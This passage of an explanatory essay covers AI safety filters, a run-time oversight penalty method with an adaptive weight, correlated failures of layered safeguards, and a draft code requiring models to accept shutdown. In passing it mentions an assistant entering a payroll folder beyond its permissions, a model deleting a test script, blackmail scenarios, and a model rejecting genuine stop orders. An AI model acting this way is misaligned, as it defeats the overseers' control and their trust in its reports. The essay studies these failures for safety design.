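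The theorem doesn't conflict with the snake results either, because it applies only if the same filter stays on after training. With their shield on, the snakes trained with one won about as often as the snake trained without one. Under the theorem, an agent can still depend completely on its filter. Suppose a car earns points for getting close to a wall quickly without hitting it. A policy that always chooses full speed can get the top score if the filter brakes at the last safe moment, so the reward gives the car no incentive to learn to brake.

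A perfect filter is a strong assumption. A filter that blocks too much takes good policies away from the agent. The strictest snake shield did this by blocking any move with even a slight risk, so the snake sometimes had to leave an apple uneaten while its opponent collected enough to win. A filter that blocks too little loses the safety guarantee.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated robot car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and driving fast in a circle inside walls. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car would stop safely. It had no violations in any training run. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and let some violations through, though fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method. With either filter, final scores matched or beat those of the unfiltered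 methods.

The first filter worked because a stationary car is known to be safe and the simulator was accurate. An office assistant can often stop safely too, but no simulator can predict whether an email will lead to harm a month later. For an agent like this, the theorem is a good reason to train and deploy with the same filter, but it can't guarantee that the filter won't reduce performance.

### A penalty applied at run time

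Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* introduced in May 2026, takes the penalty from attainable utility preservation (AUP) out of training and applies it while the agent works. In place of AUP's auxiliary goals, CCO uses overseers, which can be smaller language models, simple rules or anything else that gives each action a score. It then picks the action with the highest value of

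U(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U(s, a) is the agent's own score for action a in state s, qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for it, and a₀ is a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing or asking a person.

Suppose the office assistant gives a score of 8 to emailing a full customer list to a supplier and 5 to the fallback, asking the manager first. Two overseers score the email at 2 and 3 and the fallback at 8 and 9. Each overseer scores the email 6 points below the fallback, for a total difference of 12. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the email's score drops to 8 − 2.4 = 5.6, and the assistant sends it. With a weight of 0.3, the score drops to 4.4, and the assistant asks the manager. The switch happens at a weight of (8 − 5)/12 = 0.25.

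The penalty uses the size of each difference and ignores its direction. If the overseers thought an action was much better than the fallback, CCO would penalize it just as heavily. This weakness comes from AUP.

#### How the weight adjusts

Choosing the weight was one of the hardest parts of using an impact penalty. CCO starts with any reasonable weight and changes it after every action:

new λ = λ + η · (ℓ − α)

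Here ℓ is the loss from the last action, from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst harm), α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η is the step size. This is almost the same rule that sets the penalty weight in constrained reinforcement learning, except that it keeps running after training.

With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.1, a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. The weight therefore stays the same on average if one action in twenty does harm.

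The method also comes with a guarantee. Let λ_safe be the weight at which the agent would choose the fallback in every situation, and let λ₀ be the starting weight. After n actions,

average loss ≤ α + ( (λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / n

Suppose the target is 0.05, the safe weight is 1, the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.1. The bound is 0.16 after 100 actions and 0.06 after 1,100.

The proof only requires adding up the changes in the weight. Once the weight passes 1, the agent always uses the fallback, which does no harm, so the weight falls again. It can therefore never go above 1.1. A rise of 1.1 at a step size of 0.1 corresponds to a total loss of 11 above the target, so the total can't exceed 5 + 11 = 16 in the first 100 actions or 55 + 11 = 66 in the first 1,100. The argument makes no assumption about which situations the agent meets, so the bound would hold even if an opponent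 chose them.

Good overseers shorten the early period. In the email example, a weight of 0.25 was enough. If the overseers' scores for the email and the fallback had differed by only 1 in total, the weight would have had to reach 3. If that were the hardest case the assistant faced, the extra loss the bound allows would rise from 3.5 to 31. If the overseers saw no difference between a harmful action and the fallback, no weight would be high enough, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

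A long safe period can also weaken the limit. The general version of the rule sets no minimum weight, so 200 harmless actions in the example would take the weight from 0 to −1. A negative weight rewards the agent for deviating from the fallback. The agent could then do the maximum harm 22 times in a row before the weight reached 1, compared with 11 times starting from 0. Preventing the weight from falling below zero fixes this without affecting the bound.

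#### Results in text games

The researchers tested CCO on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records ethical violations in text adventures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about five available actions at each step. Five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the fallback was whichever action had the fewest violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum.

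Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Limit | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations / points | *Pendragon Rising*: violations / points |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% / 35.0 | 0% / 250.0 |
| CCO, target 5% | 6.2% / 39.5 | 6.1% / 316.2 |
| CCO, target 10% | 10.9% / 49.0 | 8.2% / 332.2 |
| CCO, target 15% | 12.7% / 55.5 | 12.0% / 343.3 |
| No limit | 21.5% / 54.0 | 30.0% / 435.0 |

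CCO kept violations close to the targets, with a small excess at 5%, as the bound would suggest after only 100 steps. At the 15% target, the agent lost no points in the first game and 21% of its points in the second. At the 5% target, it lost 27% in both.

However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the violations, so the same model proposed the actions, identified the fallback and reported the losses. If it didn't detect a harm, the weight wouldn't rise and the violation would probably be missing from the results too. The experiment shows that CCO can hold a measured rate near a target, but not that it holds the true rate there.

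#### Comparison with a fixed weight

A gridworld experiment compared CCO with a fixed-weight penalty, which the researchers called AUP even though they applied it at run time and didn't train an agent with it. The agent had to cross a grid where eight species of animal lived, and any step onto an occupied square counted as a violation. Animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and a year lasted 50 steps.

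With settings that gave both versions a violation rate of about 23%, CCO earned a reward of 70 and the fixed weight earned 62. CCO's violation rate also varied much less between runs. The next comparison used single trips of 70 steps in each season.

| Trip | Harm to animals | Longest wait | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, fixed weight | 88 | 24 steps | 34 |
| Summer, CCO | 61 | 14 steps | 24 |
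| Winter, fixed weight | 19 | 33 steps | 19 |
| Winter, CCO | 55 | 12 steps | 36 |

The fixed weight was too low for summer and too high for winter, while CCO adapted to both. But the agent did nearly three times as much harm in winter under CCO as under the fixed weight, and slightly more over the two trips together (116 compared with 107). The researchers consider this the right trade-off because the agent got more done. The extra harm also follows from CCO's design, which lowers the weight when an agent has recently done little harm and so gives it more freedom to cause harm.

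#### What the method needs

Someone or something has to observe the losses. Random measurement errors and delays matter less as the agent takes more actions. If each loss in the worked example were observed 50 steps late, the bound after 1,100 actions would rise from 0.06 to about 0.11. Consistent errors don't average out, so if the monitor missed half of all violations, the measured rate could meet a 5% target while the true rate was 10%. For an office assistant, many losses would never be reported, such as a leaked customer list that nobody traces back to an email.

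CCO also needs a harmless fallback. In office work, asking a person is usually harmless, but when a car is already sliding on ice, there may be no such fallback.

The most serious weakness is that CCO is poorly suited to rare disasters, as the researchers themselves say. It controls the long-run average loss and reacts only after a loss occurs. Because a single loss can't count for more than 1, an assistant that wiped the company's main server would raise its weight by 0.095 and could then bring the average back down over years of harmless work. The researchers recommend monitoring individual actions separately for this kind of risk.

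### Two limits that might fail together

The simplest combination is to train an agent to be careful and also put a runtime guard around it. Suppose each limit fails in 5% of dangerous cases. If the failures are independent, both limits fail together in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of those cases, or 25 in 10,000. If the failures always coincide, the second limit adds nothing, and both fail in 5% of cases, or 500 in 10,000.

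In general,

chance that both fail = chance that training fails × chance that the guard fails when training has failed

The guard's failure rate can be much higher in cases where the training penalty has failed than it is overall. Suppose 90% of cases are easy, and the penalty and the guard each fail in 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because they involve an unusual kind of chemical order, and each limit fails in 41% of those. Each limit then fails in 5% of cases overall. Even if the two failures are independent within each group, both limits fail in about 1.7% of all cases, nearly seven times the 0.25% you would get by multiplying the two overall rates.

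#### Why failures coincide

A designer who overlooks a harm when writing the training penalty may also overlook it when writing the runtime filter. If nobody at the company thinks of hoarded passwords as harmful, neither the penalty nor the filter will cover them. Adding more filters based on the same list of harms wouldn't help, and neither would tests based on that list.

Two learned limits can also share a weakness, as Claude and Anthropic's preference model seemed to do in the blackmail scenarios. The risk is greatest when the agent and the monitor are the same model, as in the MACHIAVELLI test of CCO.

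A single mistake can defeat both limits. The configuration error in Anthropic's security tests broke the isolation. It also meant Claude's instructions wrongly described the open internet as a simulation, so Claude had less reason to be cautious about the systems it was attacking.

A training failure can make the guard more likely to fail too, because a capable agent whose training has failed may look for a way around its guard. The guard's record with well-behaved agents is then weak evidence of how well it would work when the company needed it.

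Training an agent behind a filter also makes the agent depend on the filter. The snake that trained behind an ordinary shield had learned least about the collisions that the shield prevented, so it would be weakest in those situations if the shield broke. A company that wants two separate layers should therefore test the agent with the filter off, and include some training in which the agent learns about harm without relying on the filter.

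#### Checking for shared failures

To find out how much a second limit adds, a company can run the guard on the cases where training failed, since testing each limit separately would not show how often both fail together. Suppose the agent behaves badly in 50 out of 1,000 tests and the guard has a 5% failure rate. If the guard's failures were independent of the training failures, it would miss two or three of the 50. If it misses 10, both limits fail in 1% of all tests, four times the rate expected from independent failures.

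Limits that depend on different kinds of information are less likely to fail together, but very different limits often cover different harms. A spending cap would not stop a misdirected email, so the company would still have only one layer against that harm, with its full 5% failure rate.

### Training a model to accept its guards

Training can also support a guard by teaching the agent not to work around it. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, includes this restriction in its description of how the company's models should behave. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page document is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct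 for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The code requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task if completing it would require working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

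The rule about failing tasks addresses a common way for guards to break. The office assistant got into the payroll folder only to finish its job, and GPT-5.2 probably deleted a test script for the same reason. A model that had learned Microsoft's rule would have reported both failures and stopped. Its guards would then mainly have to catch mistakes, which is much easier than stopping an agent looking for gaps in them.

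If the training fails, though, the guard is the only protection against an agent that may be trying to get past it. A model that accepts limits in familiar tests might not accept them in a new kind of task, so the company can't weaken the guard by assuming the model will cooperate. The draft is only a statement of intent until Microsoft trains a model on it and publishes the results.

Models will also need to recognize which obstacles are rules. A locked folder might be a deliberate restriction or a mistake in the permissions, and the error message is the same either way. An assistant that treats every error as a rule will give up on a lot of ordinary work, while one that assumes errors are accidents will bypass real restrictions. The same problem arises with orders to stop, as when Claude Opus 4.6 rejected genuine ones because it suspected an attacker. Asking a person would settle many of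 these cases, if the assistant can reliably reach someone with the authority to answer.
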